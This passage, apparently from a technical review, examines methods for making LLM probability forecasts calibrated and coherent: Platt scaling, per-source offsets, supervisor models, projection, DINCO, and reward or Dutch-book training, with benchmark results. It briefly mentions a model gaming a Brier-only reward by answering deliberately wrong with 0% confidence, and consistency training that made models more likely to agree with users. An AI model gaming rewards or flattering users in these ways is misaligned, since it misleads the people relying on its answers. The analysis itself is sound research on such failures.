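Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster answers yes/no questions about future events. Ten copies of a language model, by default OpenAI's o3, search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervisor model then checks their reasoning for disagreements and searches further to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor reports high confidence in it, and otherwise averages the ten probabilities. Platt scaling with no intercept then moves the result further from 50%.

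The sharpening is meant to undo hedging, which prompt changes mostly failed to fix. In one example, o3 had to forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It calculated that the record had more than a 99% chance of surviving any given week, but lowered its answer to 97% to allow for unknowns. Sharpening raises that 97% to 99.8%. It helps less with badly hedged answers in the middle of the scale. In the earlier example, the 60% that should have been 85% rises only to 67%, and reaching 85% would take a slope of about 4.3.

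Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes questions from prediction markets and public datasets such as economic statistics. The uncorrected average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed slope of √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on an older set of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
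| Averaging log-odds, then extremizing | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

(For the middle column, they scored each question with a correction fitted to all the others.)

The fixed slope lowered the Brier score by 5.6%, almost as much as a slope fitted to the benchmark. A slope fitted to the older questions gave only about half the improvement. The best slope for this benchmark was 2.27, but Alur and colleagues kept $\sqrt{3}$ to avoid tailoring the system to one test. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%, which the map changes most. For example, it changes 75% to 87%.

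The median forecast of a group of superforecasters scored 0.1110 on these questions, better than the AIA Forecaster's uncorrected average and worse than its corrected one, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Sharpening also improved the superforecasters' score, with a best slope of 1.72, but the AIA Forecaster still scored better.

Alur and colleagues didn't report calibration error, so the lower Brier score is the only evidence that the correction improved calibration. They also didn't test coherence. They could have done so with ForecastBench's larger question set, which includes conjunctions of questions, but they used the smaller set because it had human forecasts for comparison.

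### Separate offsets for each source of questions

A single slope assumes that the model makes the same kind of error everywhere. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, drops part of that assumption. His system, also tested on ForecastBench, fits one slope $a$ and one intercept $b$ for all questions, plus an offset $\delta_s$ for each source $s$:

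$$p' = \sigma\big(a\cdot\mathrm{logit}(p) + b + \delta_s\big).$$

The fitting procedure penalizes large offsets, so a source's offset can differ greatly from the others only with enough evidence. Murphy's reason for using separate offsets is that the model tends to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. But an offset moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, so it can correct probabilities that are generally too high or too low. Making one source's forecasts less extreme and another's more extreme would require separate slopes.

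The evidence that this helps is weak. An early version of the paper reported that a single map for all sources gained 2.0 points on a 100-point index, and that adding offsets raised the gain to 2.3. That index averaged absolute errors, which reward a forecaster for overstating its certainty. In the revised version, Murphy calculates the index from the average Brier score. He also warns that his calibration results may be optimistic, because the data used to fit each correction could include the question being tested, with a different deadline.

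Offsets also create contradictions between sources. Suppose the offset is −0.3 for Polymarket and +0.3 for another market, Manifold, with a slope of 1 and no shared intercept. If both list the same question and the model answers 50% each time, the recalibrated answers are 43% and 57%. Separate maps can also reverse the order of the probabilities of nested events. Suppose the model gives 45% to a Polymarket question on whether a candidate will win by at least 1%, and 40% to a Manifold question on whether the candidate will win by at least 5%. Recalibration changes these answers to 38% and 47%.

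Each offset may be right on average for its own platform, because platforms choose different questions. When an event is listed on both platforms, the averages don't determine which offset applies to it. A question typed into an assistant usually has no source platform, so the operator would have to assign it to a category, and a small change in wording could change the category and therefore the answer.

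### One set of forecasts, several treatments

Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy and coherence together. They started with ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026, after the release of every model they used. The test set had 243 questions from markets and 1,344 from datasets. Each group makes up half of every score, so one market question counts as much as about 5.5 dataset questions.

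For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones: its negation, alternatives that complete a partition, and a chain of nested events. Another model checked the logic, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 50 approved groups of each type that they reviewed. The clusters averaged seven questions, though fewer than a quarter included a partition of three or more options. GPT-5.1 then searched the web and answered every question separately, briefly explaining its reasoning.

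Its answers were far from coherent. The probabilities it gave an event and its negation typically missed a total of 100% by 22 percentage points (root mean square), and those for larger partitions missed by 47 points.

Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to reconcile the answers. For each question, this supervisor sees the text, forecast and reasoning for the whole cluster, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes the new forecast. Training minimized

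$$0.33\,L_{\text{Brier}} + 0.34\,L_{\text{proximity}} + 0.33\,L_{\text{coherence}}.$$

The Brier term uses only the original questions, whose outcomes are known. The proximity term is the average squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The coherence term penalizes the squared gap between 100% and the total probability for each negation pair or partition. For nested events, it penalizes the amount by which a narrower event's probability exceeds a broader one's.

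The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts under each treatment. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Treatment | Brier score | Negation error | Partition error | Nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, slope √3 | +1.7% | +61% | −5% | +5% |
| Shrinking toward the cluster's average | −0.9% | −15% | −1% | −24% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told the rules, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
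| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −76% | −21% | −53% |
| Trained supervisor (mean of three training runs) | −9.3% | −89% | −90% | −83% |

(The 28% increase in partition violations mentioned earlier comes from a measure that pools negation pairs with larger partitions.)

On these forecasts, Platt scaling worsened accuracy and most measures of coherence, while projection improved both, so neither method traded one for the other. But Yuan and colleagues tested whether each treatment differed significantly from their supervisor, and didn't test Platt scaling or projection against the original forecasts, so the 1.7% and 2.8% changes could be partly chance. Many questions in the dataset also differ only in their deadlines, so the test set contains less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

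Perfect coherence didn't guarantee better accuracy. GPT-5.1 was given a cluster's questions, its own earlier forecasts and the rules those forecasts had to satisfy. Its revised forecasts followed every rule, but its Brier score got worse. Unlike projection, this method let GPT-5.1 reassess all the events, and it did so without the evidence behind its first answers.

The supervisor's answers were still not fully coherent, with a typical gap of about 7 points for negation pairs and 15 points for larger partitions. The reconciliation also covers only one cluster at a time. If one user asks about Adams and another about Baker, each question gets its own cluster, and the two clusters can give different answers about Baker. Projection within each cluster has the same limitation. To make the answers agree across users, an operator would have to put both questions in one cluster or store and reuse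 earlier answers.

### Why projection's gain was small

Projection can make a correct forecast worse. Yuan and colleagues return to the forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both answers improve. If they are 40% and 30%, projection makes the first answer wrong when it had been right.

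The total expected penalty still falls in the second case, as the domination theorem guarantees. The squared distances from the true probabilities sum to 0.040 before projection and 0.025 after.

But the headline Brier scores count only the original questions, and the guarantee doesn't cover those on their own. The effect is visible in the negation pairs. If $p$ is the forecast for an event, $n$ the forecast for its negation and $y$ the outcome, projecting the pair replaces $p$ with the average of $p$ and $1-n$. The new penalty is

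$$\Big(\tfrac{p+1-n}{2}-y\Big)^2 = \tfrac12(p-y)^2 + \tfrac12(1-n-y)^2 - \tfrac14(p+n-1)^2.$$

Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on their negations, with an average squared gap of 0.0468. Projecting the pairs alone would therefore give both sets of questions a score of about 0.1524. The average over both sets would fall by 7%, but the score on the original questions would get slightly worse, because GPT-5.1 answered negated questions less accurately and projection gives the two answers equal weight.

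The 2.8% improvement on the original questions must therefore depend on the partitions and nested events. A projection that weighted the original answer more heavily than the negated one might have done better, but the operator would need past outcomes to choose the weights.

### Where the supervisor's accuracy came from

The supervisor improved accuracy more than projection did because its input included the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues retrained it several times, leaving out one component each time, and also gave the full prompt to GPT-5.1 without training it.

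| Version | Brier score | Negation error | Partition error | Nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervisor | −9.3% | −89% | −90% | −83% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −85% | −87% | −79% |
| Without the coherence penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −67% | −37% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −72% | −57% | −50% |
| GPT-5.1 without training | −5.8% | −22% | −19% | −2% |

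Without the reasoning, the supervisor was almost as coherent, but its accuracy gain fell to about that of projection. Since its training used outcomes, this version could still have learned to correct general biases from the question texts and the numbers. Either the forecasts contained little such bias or a model of this size couldn't detect it.

Removing either the coherence penalty or the related questions did not significantly change the full supervisor's Brier score. A supervisor that read ten runs of one question, and so never saw a contradiction between different questions, became almost as accurate as the full supervisor. The simple average of ten runs was not significantly less accurate either. The experiment therefore shows that a model can make forecasts both more coherent and more accurate, but it doesn't show that the greater coherence caused the greater accuracy.

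Conversely, the supervisor became more coherent even when trained without a coherence penalty, and its partition error fell by two-thirds. When it answers any question in a cluster, it receives the evidence for all of them, so its answers rest on the same information. As explained earlier, that is the condition under which a forecaster can be both calibrated and coherent. Adding the penalty removed most of the remaining contradictions without measurably reducing accuracy.

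Averaging ten runs shows how much of the incoherence was random. If the runs vary independently, the average removes nine-tenths of the noise in the squared error. Negation error fell by 76%, so about 85% of it was noise. Partition error fell by only 21%, so less than a quarter of it was noise, and averaging more runs would not remove the rest.

### Why partition error fell under Platt scaling

If the probabilities for a partition of three or more options sum to 100%, sharpening them always lowers the total. GPT-5.1's probabilities did not sum to 100% even before sharpening, and most of the persistent error came from totals above 100%. Yuan and colleagues don't report the average total, but it can be worked out from another of their baselines.

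That baseline multiplied every forecast by the same factor, slightly below 1. Nesting violations shrink in proportion to the forecasts, and they fell by 4.94%, so each forecast must have fallen by $\lambda = 0.0494$ of its value. If $D$ is the amount by which a partition's total exceeds 1, the average squared error after this change is

$$(1-\lambda)^2\,\mathbb{E}[D^2] - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[D] + \lambda^2.$$

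The partition error fell from 0.2237 to 0.1787 after the change. Solving for the average excess gives $\mathbb{E}[D] \approx 0.275$, so the probabilities in a partition added up to about 128% on average. The same calculation for negation pairs gives about 103%.

Sharpening can bring such totals closer to 100%, but it doesn't always. Answers of 40%, 40% and 48% add up to 128%, and a slope of $\sqrt{3}$ lowers them to 33%, 33% and 47%, a total of 113%. Answers of 60%, 55% and 13% also add up to 128%, but sharpening changes them to 67%, 59% and 4%, a total of 129%. Partitions whose totals were already right or too low also get worse. These effects nearly cancelled out, so partition error fell by only 5%.

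The two probabilities in a negation pair summed to close to 100% on average, so sharpening had no large excess to remove. The gaps were mostly noise, and the map magnifies gaps in the middle of the scale.

### Why the same slope helped one system and hurt the other

A slope of $\sqrt{3}$ can worsen the Brier score even when the original forecasts need some sharpening. It moves a 60% forecast to 67%, which raises the average penalty if the event happens less than 63.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two. If the true frequency is 62%, a smaller slope would improve the score, but $\sqrt{3}$ overshoots and worsens it. Yuan and colleagues tried only that slope, with no intercept, while their supervisor learned from about a year of past questions, so the experiment compares an unfitted method with a fitted one.

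The AIA Forecaster combines ten runs before it sharpens, whereas Yuan and colleagues sharpened single runs. Their appendix describes the inputs to Platt scaling as averages too, but their results rule this out. They report a squared negation error of 0.076 after sharpening. The error was 0.0112 for the ten-run averages, and their scaling can at most triple it, so sharpening the averages could have raised it to no more than 0.034.

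Single runs are noisier. The improvement in Brier score from averaging ten runs suggests that a single GPT-5.1 forecast typically differed from the long-run average forecast for that question by about 10.5 points. The same calculation gives 6.8 points for the AIA Forecaster's individual runs, and averaging ten of them reduces this to about 2.

Sharpening magnifies this noise along with the useful part of the forecast. If it increased the run-to-run variance by 61%, as it did the negation error, it added about 0.007 to the Brier score, which is more than the observed increase of 0.0025. For ten-run averages, the added noise would be a tenth as large. On this rough estimate, the correction might have improved GPT-5.1's forecasts if the researchers had averaged them first, but they didn't report that combination.

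The forecasts may also have needed a different correction. Multiplying every forecast by 0.95 improved the Brier score by 1.2%. Doing this to calibrated forecasts would worsen their expected score, so GPT-5.1 probably gave high probabilities to too many events that didn't happen. A negative intercept could correct that, but a slope above 1 would push forecasts above 50% even higher.

The question sets also differed. Alur and colleagues weighted all 498 of their questions equally, and only 76 came from markets, while market questions made up half of the later paper's score. The later paper doesn't break down the effect of Platt scaling by question type, so we can't tell from it whether the mix made a difference.

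### What happens when calibration error is measured

Like the AIA Forecaster's evaluation, Yuan and colleagues' experiment does not report calibration error, but the partition totals show some of it. Exactly one option in each partition comes true, so an average total of 128% means that the forecasts were too high by an average of 28 points per partition, or 7 points per option if each partition has four options.

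Restoring coherence reduces this error. Projection removes the excess completely. The supervisor removed at least 46% of it, since its remaining partition error implies that its average total was within 15 points of 100%. These figures cover only the average level of the forecasts, not whether events given 70% happened 70% of the time, before or after the adjustment.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, measured calibration error before and after recalibration. They fitted a form of Platt scaling that uses the probability itself instead of its log-odds on questions from Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus, then tested it on 1,614 later questions from the same sites. For Claude Sonnet 4, calibration error fell from 10.4 to 3.4 points and the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. The models they tested were overconfident, whereas the AIA Forecaster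 hedged, so a slope of $\sqrt{3}$ would have made their overconfidence worse.

The fitted corrections didn't carry over to another site. The correction for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B lowered its calibration error from 11.1 to 7.9 points on the original two sites. On 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, the same correction raised calibration error from 9.7 to 14.8 points and the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251. An operator who fits a correction to public forecasting questions could make an assistant's answers to the operator's own users less calibrated.

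Dai and colleagues got better results on Kalshi with a small language model that reads the question along with the original forecast. This lets it adjust two 60% forecasts differently, which a pointwise map can't do. It lowered Qwen3-32B's calibration error to 5.9 points and its Brier score to 0.228. But it adjusts one forecast at a time, and Dai and colleagues didn't test whether its answers to related questions agreed.

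## Training and prompting models for coherent or calibrated answers

The small model that Dai and colleagues trained corrects forecasts after another model has made them. Developers can also train the forecasting model by rewarding it for calibrated confidence or for answers that agree with each other. Or they can leave the model unchanged, ask it extra questions, and use its replies to adjust its answer to the user's question.

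### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers often train models to reason by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward:

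$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward works out to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its true probability.

Both parts of the reward are necessary, because under the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn the best possible score. The type of penalty also matters. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being correct. With the Brier penalty, giving that answer with a stated confidence of 60% earns 0.36 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. With a logarithmic penalty, the first would earn −0.07 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would be better. Damani and colleagues extend their guarantee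 to other proper scores with a bounded penalty, but the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a data set whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. They then tested it on held-out HotpotQA questions and on six other data sets.

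| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error (points) | Other data sets: accuracy | Other data sets: calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

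Training with the correctness reward alone produced the same calibration errors as claiming 100% confidence in every answer would. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar data sets, the error was still 21 points, about half its level before training.

Prompting reduced calibration error much less than training did. Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 9 points even when told to skip that analysis.

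Other work has applied similar rewards with mixed results. Bani-Harouni and colleagues, in *Rewarding Doubt*, also trained models to state calibrated confidence, and found that the improvement carried over to unseen tasks. Forecasting may be harder because the probability is the answer, so there is no separate answer to mark right or wrong. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report that reinforcement learning with such rewards makes forecasts less calibrated, even though a proper score should in principle improve calibration. But *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtained a calibration error of 4.2 points by training a 14-billion-parameter model on 110,000 questions and combining seven of its predictions. The resulting forecasts were better calibrated than those of OpenAI's o1 and about as accurate.

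Damani and colleagues also tested one kind of coherence. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. Since at most one can be correct, the total should not exceed 100%. On HotpotQA, the totals for the model trained with the Brier penalty clustered around 100%. On less familiar questions, its totals were above 100%, but closer to 100% than those of the model trained only for correctness.

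Calibration training therefore made answers more coherent where it worked best. This fits the earlier result that a forecaster who uses the evidence perfectly is both calibrated and coherent. But the test covered only rival answers to the same question, not negations, nested events or conjunctions.

### Asking related questions before answering

ArbitrageForecaster, which Paleka and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, tries to make answers coherent without training. When a question arrives, it

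1. writes logically related questions, such as the negation;
2. has the model answer each of them separately;
3. finds the coherent probabilities with which a bettor could make the largest guaranteed profit against those answers, and returns the one for the original question.

Suppose the model gives an event 80% and its negation 40%. The second answer implies 60% for the event. Paleka and colleagues calculate profits with a logarithmic rule, under which averaging the log-odds of 80% and 60% gives the best coherent probability. ArbitrageForecaster therefore returns 71%.

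This is projection using the distance corresponding to the logarithmic score. Its accuracy guarantee applies to the two answers together, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of them.

ArbitrageForecaster's answers can still contradict each other. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. ArbitrageForecaster compares each question with the next rewording, so it returns about 55% for the original and 65% for the first rewording, which are still 10 points apart.

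Applying the method repeatedly, using each round's output as the next round's input, can help. If rewording adds independent random noise to the log-odds, one round halves the typical gap and four rounds reduce it to about a quarter. However, each round can double the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds of comparing questions with their negations can require 16 forecasts for a single answer.

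Paleka and colleagues tested up to four rounds of correction. More rounds made the forecasts more consistent with the rule used to correct them. The improvement was largest for negation, smaller for rewording and smallest for the law of total probability. Correcting for negation and rewording together improved consistency with both rules.

However, correcting forecasts to satisfy one rule didn't reliably make them more consistent with the other rules or more accurate. For example, correcting for negation can't help a forecaster who gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing, because each pair already sums to 100%.

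### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

A coherence rule can improve calibration when the way a model violates it shows how overconfident the model is. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that models are suggestible, meaning that when a model knows little about a subject, merely mentioning a claim in the prompt can make it more confident in that claim. In their example, a model that doesn't know who the actor Kang Ji-hwan is might give a 60% probability that he was born in 1980 and also 60% that he was born in 1990.

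DINCO measures this effect by asking the model separately for its confidence in each rival answer. Suppose the model also gives 30% to 1985. The three confidences sum to 150%, so DINCO divides each by 1.5, which lowers the confidence in 1980 from 60% to 40%. It then averages that 40% with the share of sampled answers that are also 1980. If one of five samples is 1980, the final confidence is 30%, the average of 40% and 20%.

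The model generates the rivals itself, so some may overlap. If "1980" appeared again in different words, also with 60%, the total would rise to 210% and the confidence would fall to 29% for no good reason. DINCO therefore uses a small language model to judge whether the claims repeat or contradict one another. If $f(c)$ is the model's confidence in claim $c$, and $w(c)$ is a weight that is small for claims that repeat another rival or don't contradict the original claim $c_0$, the adjusted confidence is

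$$\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w(c)\,f(c)\right)}.$$

Because of the maximum in its denominator, DINCO lowers totals above 100% but never raises totals below 100%. It leaves those lower totals alone because the correct answer may be missing from the list. It would not change the sharpened election forecasts, which sum to 85%.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested DINCO on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. In the table, confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token "yes" when it is asked whether an answer is correct.

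| Method | Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA: calibration error (points) | Brier score | GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA: calibration error (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer alone | 24.0 | 0.242 | 54.7 | 0.549 |
| Divided by the total for all rivals | 17.1 | 0.190 | 16.4 | 0.222 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 23.6 | 0.244 | 22.0 | 0.252 |
| DINCO | 9.7 | 0.155 | 8.9 | 0.183 |

Dividing by the total improved calibration and the Brier score, and averaging the result with agreement among samples improved them further. Averaged across the models tested, DINCO's calibration error was 9.9 points lower than the best alternative's on TriviaQA and 9.2 points lower on SimpleQA. Even agreement among 100 samples was less calibrated than DINCO with ten calls to the model.

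The gains depend on identifying the rivals correctly. Dividing by the total without the weights for overlapping claims raised Qwen3-8B's calibration error to 35.8 points, worse than making no adjustment. Results were also weaker when GPT-4.1 wrote its confidence as a number and listed the rivals itself, as it must when users can't access its token probabilities. DINCO's calibration error was then 16.1 points, and its Brier score of 0.251 was no better than answering 50% every time.

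DINCO improves more than calibration because it uses a model's total confidence across the possible answers, which helps indicate whether the chosen answer is right. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-8B's total was higher on average when its chosen answer was wrong. DINCO can therefore lower one 60% answer to 40% and leave another unchanged, which a pointwise map cannot do.

Getting this information requires asking about each rival separately. Andrews and Sarkar found that asking about related events together makes some models' answers far more coherent. However, a model can make the numbers add up without knowing which answer is right. When Qwen3-8B listed several guesses and their probabilities in a single reply, its calibration error was 34.1 points.

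### The case for coherence as a training target

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers should train models directly to give consistent answers. Standard training scores each response separately, so it never penalizes a contradiction between two responses. They propose adding a term that scores related responses together:

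$$\max_\theta \; \Big[\, L(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big] \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ measures its ordinary performance. The function $\phi$ scores the consistency of the responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to the related prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$. In the simplest case, it is 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they aren't. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to consistency.

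Training for consistency is attractive partly because checking whether two answers agree is often easier than finding the right answer, and may not require knowing it. A developer could train a model to make consistent forecasts for 2040 without waiting for the outcomes. Pres and colleagues also treat calibration as a form of self-consistency, in which a model's stated confidence should match how often its repeated answers are correct, but checking this does require knowing the correct answers.

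*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a reason why more training text might not make a model's answers coherent. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts the text perfectly might give the claim 80% after a prompt in one style and 20% after a prompt in the other. A bettor could use the first prompt to sell the model a ticket for 80 cents that pays \$1 if the claim is true, then use the second to buy the ticket back for 20 cents, keeping 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. Both answers correctly predict what the writers say, so training on text alone never corrects the difference.

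However, rewarding consistency can also produce useless answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies several of their ten rules. It passes seven, failing only the multiplication rules for two and three events, because 50% of 50% is 25%, and the rule that the probability of "A or B" equals that of A plus that of "B but not A". On the news questions in their study, consistency with these three rules correlated most strongly with accuracy, so a developer who left them out would lose the most informative tests.

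In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan describe a similar problem in logical reasoning. A model that accepts neither a claim nor its negation never contradicts itself, but its answers are useless.

A model's answers can also be consistent with each other but wrong. The table compares four pairs of answers about a true claim and its negation. The bettor's profit is half the distance between the pair's sum and 100%, and the Brier score is the average over the two answers. The last column combines the profit and the Brier score using weights from one of Dragonevskiy's experiments.

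| Claim / negation | Bettor's profit | Brier score | 0.3 × profit + 0.5 × Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 20% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0275 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0% / 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Training that penalized only the bettor's profit would favor the completely false pair in the last row over the slightly incoherent but accurate pair in the second. Adding a Brier score penalty reverses that order. The two penalties don't conflict at the optimum, because projecting incoherent answers onto the coherent set always lowers their total Brier penalty.

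Pres and colleagues accept that consistency training can lead to empty answers and recommend combining it with ordinary training or limiting how much it can change the model. They also warn that the training could make models too rigid, and cite an experiment in which it made models more likely to agree with users. They don't argue that models should be perfectly consistent.

### Training against Dutch books

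In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou report an experiment with this kind of training. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, penalizes a model according to how much a bettor could win from its answers, using four types of logical relation. It improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did, both on questions like those used in training and on other kinds. The abstract gives no calibration results, so it doesn't show whether calibration worsened as coherence improved. The July 2026 version of Matta and colleagues' paper doesn't include the experiment, and says that training against violations of the multiplication and nesting rules is unexplored.

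Dragonevskiy ran more detailed experiments with and without a Brier penalty. The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and simple claims, such as that one mountain is higher than another. All the models learned to answer factual questions. Some also received a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting either on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim asked as a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English.

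Without a Brier penalty, this training reduced the guaranteed profit on negations from 0.331 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on simple reasoning questions fell to chance. The answers failed in the two ways that critics of coherence training predict. Some collapsed to 50%, while others were extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.

Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty for claims with known answers and repeated the training ten times. Comparing these runs with training on the Brier penalty alone separates the effects of the two penalties.

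| Training | Profit on negations | Profit between the two question formats |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| With Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| With Brier penalty and profit penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

A profit of 0.282 means that the probabilities of a claim and its negation typically summed to 56 points more or less than 100%. The Brier penalty alone more than halved this gap, because it taught the model the correct answer to both the claim and its negation. It didn't reduce the disagreement between formats, even though the correct answer was the same in each. The profit penalty reduced both the gap and the disagreement between formats.

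Greater coherence didn't reduce accuracy on average, though one of the ten runs lost accuracy substantially. The models trained with both penalties answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for those trained only on factual questions.

Some of the coherence carried over to a rule the training hadn't covered. If one mountain is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, the first must be higher than the third. The guaranteed profit from violations of this rule fell from 0.020 to 0.0015, which was also below the untrained model's 0.0036. ArbitrageForecaster had not reliably improved coherence on other rules, but it adjusts a model's answers without changing the model.

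Applying projection to the untrained model's answers was less reliable than training. It raised accuracy on pairs of a claim and its negation from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered accuracy on pairs of differently worded claims from 50.0% to 46.8%.

A developer also doesn't have to specify every bet in advance. In another experiment, a small neural network learned to choose among eight bets, four of which could never guarantee a profit. It wasn't told which ones, but by the end of training it placed about 75% of its stakes on the other four. Training against this network made the language model about as coherent as training against the fixed bets. Paleka and colleagues had suggested a similar remedy, in which an adversary looks for the questions on which the forecaster is likely to be least consistent.

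Dragonevskiy used the same weights for a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, and in one of four runs the model's accuracy on factual questions fell to 51%. No such drop occurred in four further runs, two with less weight on the bettor's profit and two with more weight on the Brier score. With so few runs, the best balance remains uncertain.

A model can also be overconfident even when the Dutch-book profit against it is low. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B already had almost no measured incoherence on most of the logical rules, but it was nearly certain of most of its answers. Dragonevskiy measured the trained models' accuracy but not their calibration error, so the experiments don't show whether training against Dutch books makes a model's confidence more trustworthy.

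## How the probabilities are used and which property each use needs

An error in a probability matters to users only if it changes what they do. A contradiction among the model's probabilities can change a decision that combines several of them, but not one that depends on a single probability.

### One decision at a threshold

Suppose a company will lose \$100,000 if Baker wins the election, unless it spends \$20,000 on preparations that prevent the whole loss. Preparing saves money on average if Baker's chance of winning is above 20%. The company would therefore prepare if it used the model's original answer of 25%, but not if it used the sharpened answer of 13%. If candidates like Baker win 25% of the time, using the sharpened answer costs the company an average of \$5,000 more than using the original. If they win 13% of the time, using the original answer costs an average of \$7,000 more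 than using the sharpened one.

The answers about Adams and Clark play no part in this decision, so the company loses nothing if the three fail to add up to 100%. Most miscalibration doesn't matter either, because a stated probability leads to a wrong decision only when it and the event's true chance are on opposite sides of the threshold. If $L$ is the possible loss, $t$ the threshold and $q$ the true chance, a wrong decision costs $L\,|q-t|$ on average. The company would prepare whether the model said 60% or 90%, so it needs calibrated answers only around 20%.

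An operator who controls the threshold and has outcome data doesn't need to recalibrate. Acting when the sharpened answer exceeds 20% is the same as acting when the original exceeds 31%, so moving the threshold has the same effect as applying the map. But an assistant's users work out thresholds from what they stand to gain or lose, so they need events reported at 20% to happen 20% of the time.

Those thresholds will vary. Suppose they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and measure losses in units of $L$. If the event doesn't happen, each user with a threshold $t$ below the stated probability $p$ has wasted $t$ on preparations. If it does happen, each user with a threshold above $p$ has lost $1-t$ more than necessary. The average avoidable losses are

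$$\int_0^p t\,dt = \frac{p^2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2},$$

which are half the Brier penalties. This puts a price on the guarantee for projection. Projecting the sharpened election forecasts lowered their total penalty by 0.0079. For three users with \$100,000 at stake, one asking about each candidate, that saves about \$400 in total, averaged over their possible thresholds, though not every user gains.

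### Choices and plans that use several probabilities

Suppose the company can pay \$25,000 for a contract that pays \$100,000 if Adams loses. If it asks the sharpened model "Will Adams lose?", it gets 33.1%, which values the contract at \$33,100. If it instead asks whether Baker will win and whether Clark will win, and adds the two probabilities, it gets 17.7%, which values the contract at \$17,700. Both probabilities are for the same event, but the company would buy the contract based on the first and not the second.

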